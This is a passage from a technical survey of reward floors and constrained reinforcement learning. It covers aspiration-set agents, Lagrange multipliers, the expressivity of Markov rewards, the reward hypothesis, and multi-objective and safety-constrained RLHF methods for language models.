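The agent works from a known model of an environment in which it can never return to an earlier state. For K quantities, it first finds K + 1 deterministic reference policies whose return vectors surround a point of the aspiration set. With two quantities, the three vectors form a triangle. For each state and action, it also calculates what these policies would earn from there on, which gives a smaller triangle of totals that it knows it can still reach. It then repeats the following steps:

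1. Pick one action freely, by any criterion. For each corner of the current triangle, also pick an action that moves the expected total in that direction.
2. For each of these actions, shift the aspiration set, and shrink it if necessary, until it fits inside the triangle for that action.
3. Choose probabilities for the actions so that the shifted sets average out to something inside the current aspiration set. Make the probability of the freely chosen action as high as possible.
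4. Draw an action and carry it out. Then shift and shrink its set again to fit what is achievable from the new state.

In the toy case, where both returns must be between 4 and 6, an agent whose free choice is C can play it every time. If its free choice is A, it can play A at most 60 per cent of the time and has to balance it with B.

The guarantee follows from convexity. At each step, the new aspirations average to a point inside the previous set and remain achievable. Induction backward from the end of the episode then shows that the expected total must lie in the original set. Unlike the bounds for ApproPO, the guarantee is exact and doesn't require a growing number of rounds. However, it requires a correct model. It also requires a feasible aspiration set, so the method offers no compromise when the requirements conflict.

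The way the sets shrink also affects an agent with a single floor. "At least e" corresponds to an interval from e to the highest achievable expected total, and an agent that always maximises satisfies it. After a few steps, however, the shrunken interval may end below the maximum still achievable. The agent must then avoid maximising, even though its original instruction allowed it.

The agent can use its free choice in the first step to act cautiously. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions that keep the variance of the total low or that resemble a trusted default policy. Another criterion is a state's "disordering potential", which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future from that state, whether by malfunction or on purpose. They advise against fully optimising these criteria, since that could bring back the problems of maximisation, and suggest that the agent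 instead choose at random, with higher probabilities for actions that score well.

They tested the search for reference policies, the one part of the method without a proven time limit, on random environments with ten steps, two actions and two possible outcomes per action. In 1,000 simulations for each number of quantities K from one to eight, the search needed fewer than 2K + 1 attempts on average. If the same held for learned policies, two quantities would take about five training runs, compared with the million rounds in ApproPO's bound.

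That comparison is between an average on easy problems and a worst-case guarantee. The target was a total of 5 on every quantity, which is the expected result of choosing at random in these environments. It was therefore well inside the achievable set, and a target near the edge could take more attempts. The test also doesn't measure whether the resulting agents are any safer than maximisers. Dima and colleagues believe that reinforcement learning could supply the reference policies when there is no model, but so far they report only preliminary experiments with a single quantity.

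## When floors can be replaced by a single reward

For some floors, a designer can find a single reward whose maximisation leads to acceptable behaviour, which makes the floors unnecessary, along with steering and adjustable multipliers. In the toy case, only B meets a floor of 10 on the second return, and any weighted sum with more than half of its weight on the second reward also selects only B. Fixed weights can replace floors whenever a policy the designer wants is the only one that maximises some weighted sum. Many floors have no such weights. A designer could also write a new reward from scratch, which works more often but not always.

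### When the right weights leave a tie

C is not optimal under any weights, and (5, 5) is optimal only under equal weights, when A, B and all their mixtures earn the same weighted return. A learner that outputs A has then solved the weighted problem, even though A fails floors of (4, 4).

Knowing the correct Lagrange multiplier isn't enough to find the constrained optimum. To maximise the first return with a floor of 4 on the second, the correct multiplier is 1, which makes the combined reward 10 for A, 10 for B and 8 for C. The constrained optimum, (6, 4), maximises this reward, but so do A, which misses the floor by 4, and B, which earns nothing on the first objective. The multiplier gives the highest first return the agent can earn while meeting the floor, 10 − 4 = 6, but doesn't identify a policy that achieves it.

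In the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), Csaba Szepesvári calls the belief that optimal multipliers are enough the "scalarization fallacy". An MDP with one reward always has a deterministic optimal policy, so if every deterministic policy is suboptimal for the constrained problem, the correct multipliers must leave a deterministic policy tied with the constrained solution. He compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, every strategy wins the same amount on average, but only the equal mixture is safe once the opponent can respond.

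The right policy can also depend on where the agent is likely to start, as in the two-room example. This never happens with a single reward. In Szepesvári's version, an agent in the left state can stay for no reward, or move right for +1 on the main reward and −1 on the second. An agent that starts in the right state earns 1 on both. Only the first step counts, and the expected return on the second reward must be at least 0. An agent that starts on the left half the time can always move right. If it starts on the left three-quarters of the time, it has to stay with probability 2/3, and if it always starts on the left, it can never move. No single reward makes exactly the right policy best in all three cases.

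Szepesvári's remedy is to let the multipliers change faster than the policy, the reverse of RCPO and most other constrained learners. In his simulation with one state and two actions, the policy swung between its extremes without settling when it changed faster than the multiplier. When the multiplier changed faster, the policy converged to the correct half-and-half mixture, though with oscillations. He had not seen a complete proof that this works in general.

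Adding a nonlinear term can also break the tie. Many algorithms already add a small bonus for randomness, measured by the entropy of the action probabilities. Suppose the bonus in the toy case is 1 per unit of entropy (using natural logarithms) and the multiplier is 0.959. The unique best policy then plays A 56 per cent of the time, B 37 per cent and C the rest, for a return of (5.87, 4). But the multiplier has to be accurate, since a value of 1 would give (4.94, 4.94). The bonus also isn't an ordinary reward, because it depends on the agent's own probabilities as well as on the state and action.

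### Multipliers as part of the state

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study a monitoring task with two floors. The agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, R1 and R2, and otherwise as much as possible in a middle area, R0. From R0, it has to move to R1 or R2. From either region, it can stay or return to R0. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability at every step is optimal, and the agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

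Now let a step in R0 earn 1, a step in R1 earn λ₁ and a step in R2 earn λ₂:

- If both weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time in R0, which leaves too little for the two regions.
- If λ₁ is above 1 and is the larger weight, the agent stays in R1 for ever, and likewise for R2.
- If the weights are equal and above 1, the agent can settle in either region, but spends no lasting share of its time in R0.
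- If both weights are 1, every step earns the same, so every policy is optimal.

Only the last case includes the right policy, and even there the reward does not favor it. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues conclude that constrained learning can solve problems that fixed weights cannot. They also note that the Lagrangian method need not converge to an optimal policy, as in the toy run that alternated between A and B.

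Their remedy is to make the multipliers part of the state by giving them to the policy as an extra input. During training, the algorithm samples states and multipliers, and an ordinary reinforcement learning method learns the best policy for each combination. The usual multiplier updates start only when the agent is in use, with one update after each block of steps. The agent responds at once because it has already learned what to do for the new values.

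The long-run averages then provably meet every floor with probability one. The proof assumes that some policy clears every floor by a margin, that rewards are bounded, and that each block gives unbiased estimates of the average rewards. The expected main reward is within ηB²/2 of the optimum, where η is the multipliers' step size and B is the largest possible gap between a reward and its floor in one step. In the toy case, with η = 0.1 and B = 6, the guaranteed first return is at least 4.2, while the repeating pattern A, A, B, A, B earns 6.

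In the monitoring task, drawing one deterministic policy at random and following it for ever could not offer this guarantee. Such a policy always moves from R0 to the same region, so every run would miss at least one floor. An agent with some memory can meet both floors without randomising by repeating the cycle R0, R1, R1, R0, R2, R2. The multipliers supply that memory by recording how far behind the agent has fallen in each region. They play a similar role to the remaining budget in Sauté RL, but for long-run averages instead of single episodes.

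Calvo-Fullana and colleagues tested the method in a square area with four regions, where the agent had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time. After a million training iterations, they ran the agent 100 times for 200,000 steps each. Every run met all four floors, and the averages were generally well above them. But the floors required only half of the agent's time, and there was no other reward to maximise. The experiment shows that the method can meet easy floors, but doesn't test whether it gets close to a constrained optimum.

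On the three-state version, they also ran a standard method that updates the policy and multipliers together. One multiplier passed 1 after about 382,000 rollouts, but the policy didn't switch until about 390,000 because the method had to relearn what to do. The agent with multipliers in its state switched immediately. The delay is a disadvantage, though its length partly reflects the standard method's small learning steps.

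Averaging all the policies from a Lagrangian run would also solve the problem. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues consider this impractical for neural networks, because averaging the networks' parameters doesn't average their behaviour and storing every network takes too much memory. Keeping only K of the policies would reduce the memory needed.

*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) also adds a running record of the constraint to the state. It adjusts each step's reward by the change in a smooth function of that record, whereas Sauté RL applies an unlimited penalty for exceeding the budget. The adjustments are bounded, and over a whole run they sum to the difference between the function's first and last values. Both the lost reward and the constraint violation can therefore be bounded while the agent is learning.

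### Inventing a new reward

A new reward can favour any action, whereas changing the weights only recombines existing rewards. A reward of 1 for C and 0 for A and B is enough to make the toy agent play C, but the designer must already know that C is the answer. Even then, no new reward can make the 60:40 mixture of A and B the only best policy, because the mixture's reward is a weighted average of the rewards for A and B and can't exceed both.

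In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study which sets of acceptable deterministic policies a designer can specify with a single Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, action and next state. In the strict version of the problem, every acceptable policy must be optimal and every other policy must be worse. In a looser version, acceptable policies may earn different amounts, as long as each earns more than every unacceptable one.

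They prove that for some environments and sets of policies, no such reward exists. One example is a grid in which the agent may choose any direction but must then keep to it. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm for the strict version, based on linear programming, that either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. In tests on small random environments, typically with four states and three actions, nearly every setting they tried included some sets of policies with no suitable reward. Failures were more common when the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

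Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, asks the same question for several rewards with a floor on each. An acceptable policy must meet every floor, and an unacceptable one must miss at least one. The answer depends on the policies' discounted occupancy measures. For finite sets of acceptable and unacceptable policies, the results are:

- Some number of rewards with floors is enough exactly when no unacceptable policy's occupancy measure is a mixture of acceptable ones. At most one floor per unacceptable policy is needed.
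- One reward with one floor is enough exactly when no mixture of acceptable policies has the same occupancy measure as a mixture of unacceptable ones.
- If all the policies are deterministic, floors can always separate the two sets, unless an acceptable and an unacceptable policy have the same occupancy measure.

The exception covers policies that differ only in states the agent never reaches. The result is otherwise very general, but the number of floors could be enormous, since 20 states and three actions give about 3.5 billion deterministic policies. Far fewer floors are often enough. In one of Miura's examples, a single floor excludes three unacceptable policies. But the paper gives no algorithm for finding a small set of floors.

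### The same action in both states

Suppose each episode visits state 1 and then state 2, whatever the agent does, and the agent chooses between the same two actions in each state. It should take the same action both times, but it doesn't matter which. Let x₁ and x₂ be the probabilities that it takes the first of the two actions in states 1 and 2.

The expected return from any Markov reward has the form a + bx₁ + cx₂, where a, b and c are constants. The returns of the two acceptable policies, (1, 1) and (0, 0), therefore add up to 2a + b + c, and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Because the totals are equal, the acceptable policies can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones, and if both acceptable policies are optimal, the unacceptable ones are too. No single reward therefore works under either version of Abel and colleagues' test.

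Two rewards with floors do work. The first reward pays 1 for the first action in state 1 and −1 for the first action in state 2, and the second reward is its negative. Both floors are −½:

| Policy (x₁, x₂) | First return, x₁ − x₂ | Second return, x₂ − x₁ | Meets both floors |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| (1, 0) | 1 | −1 | No |
| (0, 1) | −1 | 1 | No |

The four policies are the corners of a square, with the acceptable ones at opposite corners. A single floor divides the square along one straight line, and no straight line separates one diagonal pair from the other. Two floors give two parallel lines, and the acceptable pair lies in the band between them.

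The same is true in general, because every return is a linear function on the polytope of occupancy measures. Each floor keeps the part of the polytope on one side of a flat boundary, and several floors together keep a smaller polytope. Maximising a single reward selects a face of the original polytope, such as a corner or an edge, or the whole polytope if everything ties. In the toy case, floors of (4, 4) keep the triangle of return vectors with corners (4, 4), (6, 4) and (4, 6), which is not a face of the achievable set.

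Floors also have a limit here, because they can't distinguish between policies with the same occupancy measure. An agent that chooses between (1, 1) and (0, 0) by a fair coin toss always takes matching actions, and one that chooses between (1, 0) and (0, 1) the same way never does, but both meet the floors because both have x₁ = x₂ = ½. The floors therefore express the requirement correctly for deterministic policies but not for mixtures.

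The ordinary state is too small for this task because it leaves out the agent's first action. If the state in the second step includes that action, a single reward of 1 for a matching second action is enough, with no floors. Abel and colleagues used a similar construction in 2022 to resolve a similar example, in which the agent had to take different actions in two states.

### Is a single reward enough?

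Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that maximising the expected total of one reward can express all goals and purposes. In "Reward is Enough" (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton claimed that maximising reward in a rich enough environment could also account for intelligence and its abilities, such as perception and language. They argued that one reward can represent weighted objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk, and that a general method for maximising it would also handle these special cases, while specialised methods seldom generalise. On this view, a squirrel that maximises its survival time would learn to avoid both hunger and danger without anyone setting a floor for either.

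*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) argues that reward vectors, rather than single rewards, are the more general case. A single reward is a vector with one entry, so methods for vectors cover it, but not the reverse. An agent that learns about each reward separately can also adapt quickly when its goals change, while one that sees only the total has no basis for doing so. The paper adds that evolution selects for reproduction, yet animals have separate drives such as hunger and thirst. These drives also differ in urgency, since pain calls for an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours.

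The biological evidence shows that several signals are useful, but not that one would be insufficient in principle. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) also argues against a single reward, but accepts that a fixed function can combine several drives into one number and that the state can account for weights that change with context. Its argument is based instead on goals such as gathering food while keeping risk within a survival budget. These goals are floors, and meeting them may require the agent to randomise, whereas a single reward always has a deterministic optimal policy.

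Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out what a goal has to be like for the hypothesis to hold. They describe a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. A Markov reward can express the goal exactly when it satisfies five axioms. The preference must

1. rank every pair of distributions, with ties allowed;
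2. contain no cycles;
3. stay the same when both options are mixed with the same third option (independence);
4. have a break-even point, so that some mixture of a better and a worse option is exactly as good as any option ranked between them (continuity);
5. keep the same ranking of later histories, up to a discount factor, whatever single step comes before them.

Floors violate the independence axiom. With floors of (4, 4), A and B are both unacceptable and so equally bad. Independence then requires a half-and-half mix of A and B to be as bad as B, since mixing B with itself gives B. But the mix of A and B gives (5, 5), which is acceptable.

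Adding a reward to maximise breaks continuity as well. Suppose the agent maximises the first return with a floor of 4 on the second. The 60:40 mixture is better than C, and C is better than A, which misses the floor. But adding any more A to the mixture takes it below the floor, so it goes from better than C to worse than C without ever being equally good. Bowling and colleagues make both points with a different example. The same-action task breaks the fifth axiom, because the better second action depends on the first.

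If the axioms seem compelling, one can conclude that floors on expected returns are not sensible goals. Independence is appealing because, once a coin has landed, it seems odd for the best choice to depend on what would have happened had it landed the other way, as the best choice did in the two-room example. Someone who starts from designers' actual requirements can instead conclude that the axioms are too strict. Szepesvári takes this view and describes the reward hypothesis as limiting except for problems that have no such constraints.

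Reward floors depart further from ordinary reinforcement learning than strict priorities among rewards do. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) studies preferences that break continuity but keep independence. These preferences lead to reward vectors whose components are ranked in strict order of priority. Optimal policies for such rewards keep many of the convenient properties they have with a single reward, but optimal policies for constrained problems, such as those with floors, do not.

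*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) raises a separate concern, that a single reward forces the designer to treat all goods as comparable and measurable on one scale. Floors help because a designer can require a minimum of safety and a minimum of speed without deciding how much of one is worth a unit of the other. But the designer still has to make that decision when the floors conflict.

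Much of the disagreement is about what the reward may depend on. Suppose the toy agent plays 1,000 episodes and receives a single reward of 1 at the end if both averages are at least 4. Maximising this reward leads the agent to meet the floors, and the preference satisfies independence because it applies to whole histories. Bowling and colleagues show that the first four axioms always allow a reward that depends on the full history, though an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it. Here the running totals are enough to compute the reward. But the agent gets only one signal per 1,000 episodes and has to work out which of its choices led to it, whereas floors give it a direction to improve in after every episode.

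*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) notes that much of the history of reward has had more to do with what it makes easy to compute than with what it can express. Floors can describe goals that no single Markov reward can, but they are computationally close to single rewards, because steering, ApproPO and the Lagrangian method all meet floors by solving a series of single-reward problems. Szepesvári similarly recommends giving priority to better single-reward methods, even though constrained problems differ from single-reward ones.

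## Reward floors in the training of language models

Developers usually want a chatbot's answers to be helpful and harmless, and they may also want them to be short, accurate or funny. They face the same choice between weights and floors as the designer of a robot, with the added difficulty that nobody can write down a formula for helpfulness. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets around this by learning the reward from people's judgements. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, describe its three steps:

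1. Fine-tune a general language model on examples of good answers. The result is the reference model.
2. Ask people to compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score r. Under the usual Bradley–Terry assumption, people prefer answer y to answer y′ with probability 1/(1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y))), so they prefer an answer with a lead of one point about 73 per cent of the time.
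3. Train the language model by reinforcement learning to maximise its average score minus β times its KL divergence from the reference model. The KL divergence measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of the reference model.

The prompt is the state, the complete answer is the action, and the episode ends after one answer, as in the toy case. With several reward models, the language model's return vector consists of its average score from each.

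### From weighted sums to equal floors

Most methods for several reward models add up the scores with fixed weights. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, define a target set instead and steer towards it, following Yu and colleagues' version of Blackwell's rule. For K objectives, their target sets have the form

W(p, c) = { z : zᵢ ≥ 0 for all i, and (α₁z₁ᵖ + … + α_K z_Kᵖ)^(1/p) ≥ c }.

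The weights αᵢ add up to 1, and c is the required level. The exponent p is at most 1 and determines how far a high score on one objective can make up for a low score on another. With equal weights, the expression on the left takes these values for some return vectors from the toy case:

| Return vector | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = −∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| (8, 2) | 5 | 4.5 | 2 |
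| (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If c is 4, all three vectors are acceptable at p = 1, where the expression is an ordinary weighted average. At p = 0.5, (10, 0) is no longer acceptable. At p = −∞, the expression becomes the smallest entry of z, so only (5, 5) is acceptable. The target set is then an orthant with the same floor c on every objective, and the weights no longer matter.

A developer who wants different floors for different objectives has to shift the rewards. For floors of 1 and 3, the developer can add 2 to every score from the first reward model and use c = 3 for both. The shift is consistent with the human comparisons because the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two scores. The zero point of a reward model is therefore arbitrary. In their theory, Xiong and Singh set it by giving every reward the same average C under a known baseline model, so a common floor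 c corresponds to the same improvement, c − C, on every objective. Ready-made reward models may not follow this convention, in which case a score of 1.5 can mean something different for harmlessness than for humour.

The floor also applies to the reward minus the KL penalty, not to the reward itself. Each entry of the return vector is

zᵢ = E[rᵢ] − β · KL.

Suppose β is 0.1 and the trained model's KL divergence from the reference model is 5. The penalty is then 0.5 on every objective, so a floor of 1.5 requires an average score of 2, and a model that averages 1.8 on every objective misses all its floors. Any model that meets the floors after the penalty also meets them before it, but a developer who treats c as a minimum score will reject some models that achieve it.

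### Steering with models that already exist

Xiong and Singh use the usual steering loop with two changes. They scale the weights to add up to 1, and in each round they look for the language model that maximises the weighted score minus the KL penalty. After T rounds, the method returns an equal mixture of the T models. Because the KL penalty is not linear, the mixture's return vector can differ from the average of its components' vectors. But a mixture's KL divergence is never larger than the average of its components' divergences, so mixing can only raise the return vector above that average. When the target set is an orthant, this cannot move the vector further from the set.

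If every reward lies between 0 and B, the mixture's distance from the target set exceeds the smallest achievable distance by at most about 2B√K/√T, plus an error from learning the rewards. This error shrinks with more human comparisons, provided they cover the relevant kinds of answers, but not with more rounds.

Training a large language model in every round would be expensive. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) supplies a shortcut called MOD, which combines models that developers have already trained on one objective each. It relies on the fact that the best model for a reward r with the KL penalty has a simple form:

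π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β),

where π_ref is the reference model, x the prompt and y the answer. Let πᵢ be the best model for reward i alone. If we raise each πᵢ to the power of its weight wᵢ and multiply the results, the exponents add up to (w₁r₁ + … + w_K r_K)/β, and the powers of π_ref combine into π_ref itself because the weights add up to 1. So the best model for the weighted sum is

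π(y | x) ∝ π₁(y | x)^w₁ · … · π_K(y | x)^w_K.

The toy actions can stand for three possible answers to one prompt. The reference model gives each answer equally often, and β is 5. The best model for the first reward gives A 70 per cent of the time, B 9 per cent and C 21 per cent. The best model for the second reward swaps the figures for A and B. Combining the two models with equal weights gives A and B about 35.5 per cent each and C 29 per cent, for an average score of 4.7 on each objective. The KL penalty is only 0.02, so the combined model clears floors of (4, 4) without further training.

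The penalty also removes the ties that made fixed weights unreliable in the toy case, because it leaves exactly one best model for any given weights. With the right weights, a single combined model can be the closest achievable one, so the practical version of the method averages the weights from round to round instead of mixing the models.

The formula holds for complete answers, but MOD applies it separately to each token (a word or part of a word) as the language model writes. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* acknowledges that this may degrade performance. MOD also has to run all K models for every token.

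### Maximising the lowest score

Equal floors are closely related to max-min RLHF, in which the language model maximises its lowest average score. Chakraborty and colleagues developed it for groups of users who disagree. A single reward model trained on everyone's comparisons averages their preferences, so it tends to favour the majority. When the researchers mixed two simulated groups in equal numbers, the reward model predicted one group's comparisons with 67 per cent accuracy and the other's with 70 per cent. At a ratio of ten to one, its accuracy was 72 per cent for the majority and 42 per cent for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

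Their method first sorts the users into groups. It assigns each user to the reward model that best predicts that user's comparisons, retrains each reward model on its own users, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It then trains the language model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. At each update, it finds the group with the lowest average score and improves the model for that group. In steering terms, it always puts all the weight on the worst-off objective. *MPO* (2025) makes the same link starting from a weighted sum, where choosing the least favourable weights gives the max-min objective.

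Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on Tulu2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, using three pairs of simulated groups. GPT-4 compared its answers with those of the original model. These are the percentages of comparisons that each trained model won:

| Training method | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |
| One reward model, groups 1:1 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
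| One reward model, groups 10:1 | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

In all three pairs, the minority's percentage is 10 to 15 points higher with max-min training than with the ten-to-one reward model. The test used only 50 prompts, so each percentage has a standard error of about 7 points, and the smaller gains over the balanced reward model could easily be due to chance.

To find the same solution with floors, a developer needs to know c*, the highest lowest score that any model can achieve. Xiong and Singh prove that if the chosen floor c is slightly wrong, the closest model still has a lowest score of at least

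c* − (√K + 1) · |c* − c|.

With two objectives and a floor that is off by 0.1, the lowest score is within about 0.24 of the best possible. The proof starts from the max-min model, which falls short of each floor by at most |c* − c| and therefore lies at most √K · |c* − c| from the target set. The model closest to the target set is at least that near, and none of its shortfalls can be larger than its distance from the set.

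Treating the two directions of error separately gives a better bound. If c is too low by 0.1, the floors are feasible, so the closest model meets them and loses at most 0.1. If c is too high by 0.1, the same argument gives a loss of at most (√2 − 1) × 0.1, or about 0.04. With two objectives, aiming slightly too high is therefore safer than aiming slightly too low. But a floor far out of reach makes all the shortfalls nearly equal, so steering then amounts to maximising the plain sum of the scores.

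### Results with LLaMA2-7B

Xiong and Singh tested the practical version on LLaMA2-7B. They fine-tuned it on a public set of conversations to get a reference model, then used PPO with three existing reward models to train one model each for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. The steering loop ran for seven rounds and estimated each return vector from 100 training samples. With so few rounds, the theory offers almost no assurance, because for two objectives 2B√K/√T exceeds the range B of a reward.

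They compared the method with max-min RLHF under equal floors. The last column is the distance from the reported scores to the target set:

| Objectives and floor | Method | Scores | Lower score | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness and humour, 1.5 | Steering | (1.097, 1.297) | 1.097 | 0.45 |
| | Max-min RLHF | (1.530, 1.146) | 1.146 | 0.35 |
| Harmlessness and helpfulness, 0.5 | Steering | (0.034, 0.497) | 0.034 | 0.47 |
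| | Max-min RLHF | (−0.135, 0.393) | −0.135 | 0.64 |

Xiong and Singh count the pair of scores with the larger minimum as better and conclude that their method is more stable and performs better. By that criterion, max-min RLHF won the first comparison, 1.146 to 1.097, and also came closer to the target set. Steering won the second, scoring higher on both objectives. None of the four models met both of its floors, and only the max-min model for harmlessness and humour met one.

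The second comparison also suggests that the steering loop stopped too early. Its model missed the harmlessness floor by 0.466 and the helpfulness floor by only 0.003. At the closest achievable point, the weights are proportional to the shortfalls, so harmlessness would have more than 99 per cent of the weight. A model with those weights should score well on harmlessness, and a model in the first comparison scored 1.530 on it. Either the weights had not settled after seven rounds, or combining the models token by token lowered the score.

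With p = 0.5, steering did better against methods that use fixed weights. For harmlessness and helpfulness, it came closest to the target set under all five choices of α, at distances from 0.015 to 0.229, compared with 0.079 to 1.137 for MOD. For harmlessness and humour, it came closest under four of the five choices, but in two of those it beat MOD by 0.003 or less. The models that steering produces are MOD models with different weights, so this comparison tests the choice of weights. Using α directly as the weights can therefore be a poor way to reach a target set whose shape depends on α.

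### Several groups with their own target sets

Different groups of users may want different floors on the same rewards. Xiong and Singh give each group its own target set and steer towards the intersection, the region that every group accepts. When all the sets are orthants, the intersection is also an orthant, and its floor on each objective is the highest that any group demands.

Different groups' floors can be feasible separately but infeasible together. In the toy case, suppose one group wants floors of (6, 2) and another wants (2, 6). The agent can satisfy either group alone, but satisfying both requires at least (6, 6), which is infeasible. Steering then leads to (5, 5), which is 1 away from each group's target set.

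A second method minimises a weighted combination of the groups' distances,

(ζ₁d₁^(2q) + … + ζ_N d_N^(2q))^(1/(2q)),

where dₙ is the distance to group n's target set and ζₙ is the group's weight. With q = 1 and weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the best compromise in the example moves to (5.6, 4.4), at a distance of 0.4 from the first group's set and 1.6 from the second's. A larger q gives more attention to the worst-off group but slows the guaranteed rate of convergence. To halve the error bound, the method needs four times as many rounds with q = 1 and 16 times as many with q = 2.

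The experiments with two groups cover only the intersection. One group had a target set with p = 0.5 and the other had equal floors. The table gives the distance to the intersection for each choice of the first group's weights:

| Weights α | Harmlessness and humour: steering | Max-min variant | Harmlessness and helpfulness: steering | Max-min variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.9) | 0.408 | 0.992 | 0.230 | 1.073 |
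| (0.3, 0.7) | 0.577 | 1.171 | 0.052 | 0.123 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.708 | 0.429 | 0.015 | 0.261 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.619 | 1.342 | 0.067 | 0.204 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.406 | 0.208 | 0.184 | 0.121 |

Steering lost three of the ten comparisons, including both with weights of (0.9, 0.1), and never reached the intersection. The max-min variant is also a weak baseline. It maximises the smallest of three numbers: the two scores and a weighted sum of their square roots, so it ignores the levels the groups require.

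The comparison for harmlessness and helpfulness is effectively a one-group test. The second group's floors were zero, and the first group's target set already excludes negative scores, so the intersection is the first group's set. As expected, steering's distances match those from the earlier one-group test to within 0.001. Only the harmlessness and humour results involve two groups with conflicting demands, and steering did better in three of those five comparisons.

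### Maximising helpfulness within a limit on harm

Constrained training of language models began before target-set methods reached the field. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) maximises a helpfulness score while keeping a harm score, called the cost, below a limit. Annotators first labelled each answer as safe or unsafe according to 14 categories of harm, then compared answers separately for helpfulness and safety. They agreed on 69 per cent of helpfulness comparisons and 67 per cent of safety comparisons, but on only 62 per cent when they gave one overall preference.

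The safety labels also give the cost model a meaningful zero. The model is trained both to rank pairs correctly and to give unsafe answers a positive cost and safe answers a negative one. A cost limit of zero therefore marks the boundary between safe and unsafe answers. The zero of an ordinary reward model is arbitrary, so it cannot mark this boundary.

Dai and colleagues would have liked every answer to have a cost of at most zero, but found this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. They required instead that

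E[cost] + d ≤ 0,

where the offset d makes the limit stricter. If 90 per cent of answers have a cost of −1 and the rest have a cost of 5, the average is −0.4. The model passes with d = 0, although one answer in ten is harmful, but fails with d = 0.5. A Lagrange multiplier on the cost enforces the limit during training.

Alpaca-7B, a small open chatbot, went through three rounds of this training. Before the second and third rounds, researchers looked for prompts that still provoked harmful answers and added them to the data. On the evaluation prompts, the share of answers that human annotators labelled harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent. In human comparisons, the final model gained about 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, this means people would prefer it to the original Alpaca about 89 and 80 per cent of the time, respectively.

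Dai and colleagues also trained models with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. High and low weights improved one quality but worsened the other, and even the moderate weights, 1 and 2, did worse than the adjustable multiplier. This shows that finding a good weight by hand is difficult, but a fixed weight could still work, because with a KL penalty the right multiplier determines a single best model. The adjustable multiplier may have done better because the best fixed value lies between those they tried, or because changing the weight during training itself helps.

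*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and adds one that holds with high probability. Newer work addresses other gaps:

- *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) handles one main reward with a vector of minimum requirements on the others. Its guarantee covers the last model in the run, whereas the usual Lagrangian guarantee covers only an impractical mixture of all the models.
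- *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats a conversation as a process that may continue indefinitely, with discounting, while Safe RLHF covers single replies. It learns from human comparisons without fitting reward models, and it proves convergence to the constrained optimum.
- *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) starts from the observation that methods of this kind try out slightly altered models to see which people prefer, and that these trial models may break the limits. It requires every model used in training to meet all the harmlessness constraints, and proves that this holds with high probability.

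These advances are mainly theoretical, and work that puts theory first typically tests on small language models. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, trains Pythia-70m, which has 70 million parameters, using the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF, and tracks whether the Lagrangian objective converges. This test can support the claim that the algorithm works as designed, but a model that small provides little evidence about the safety of a modern chatbot.

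### Thresholds applied while the model writes

Acceptable thresholds can vary between users and tasks, and retraining a model for each is costly. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies the thresholds at inference time, when the model is answering prompts. Like Mannor and Shimkin's work, it refers to Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, or look for results that are good enough. Its method, SITAlign, solves a constrained optimisation problem for every token, maximising one reward while requiring the others to reach set thresholds.

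At each step, SITAlign takes the ten most likely next tokens and estimates how the finished answer would score on each reward if it continued with each token. It then raises the probability of tokens with high weighted scores. Finding the exact multipliers would take too long, so it calculates them in one step from a quadratic approximation. The thresholds apply to each prompt separately, so a very safe answer to one prompt can't offset a harmful answer to another. But because of the approximations, the thresholds may not hold exactly.

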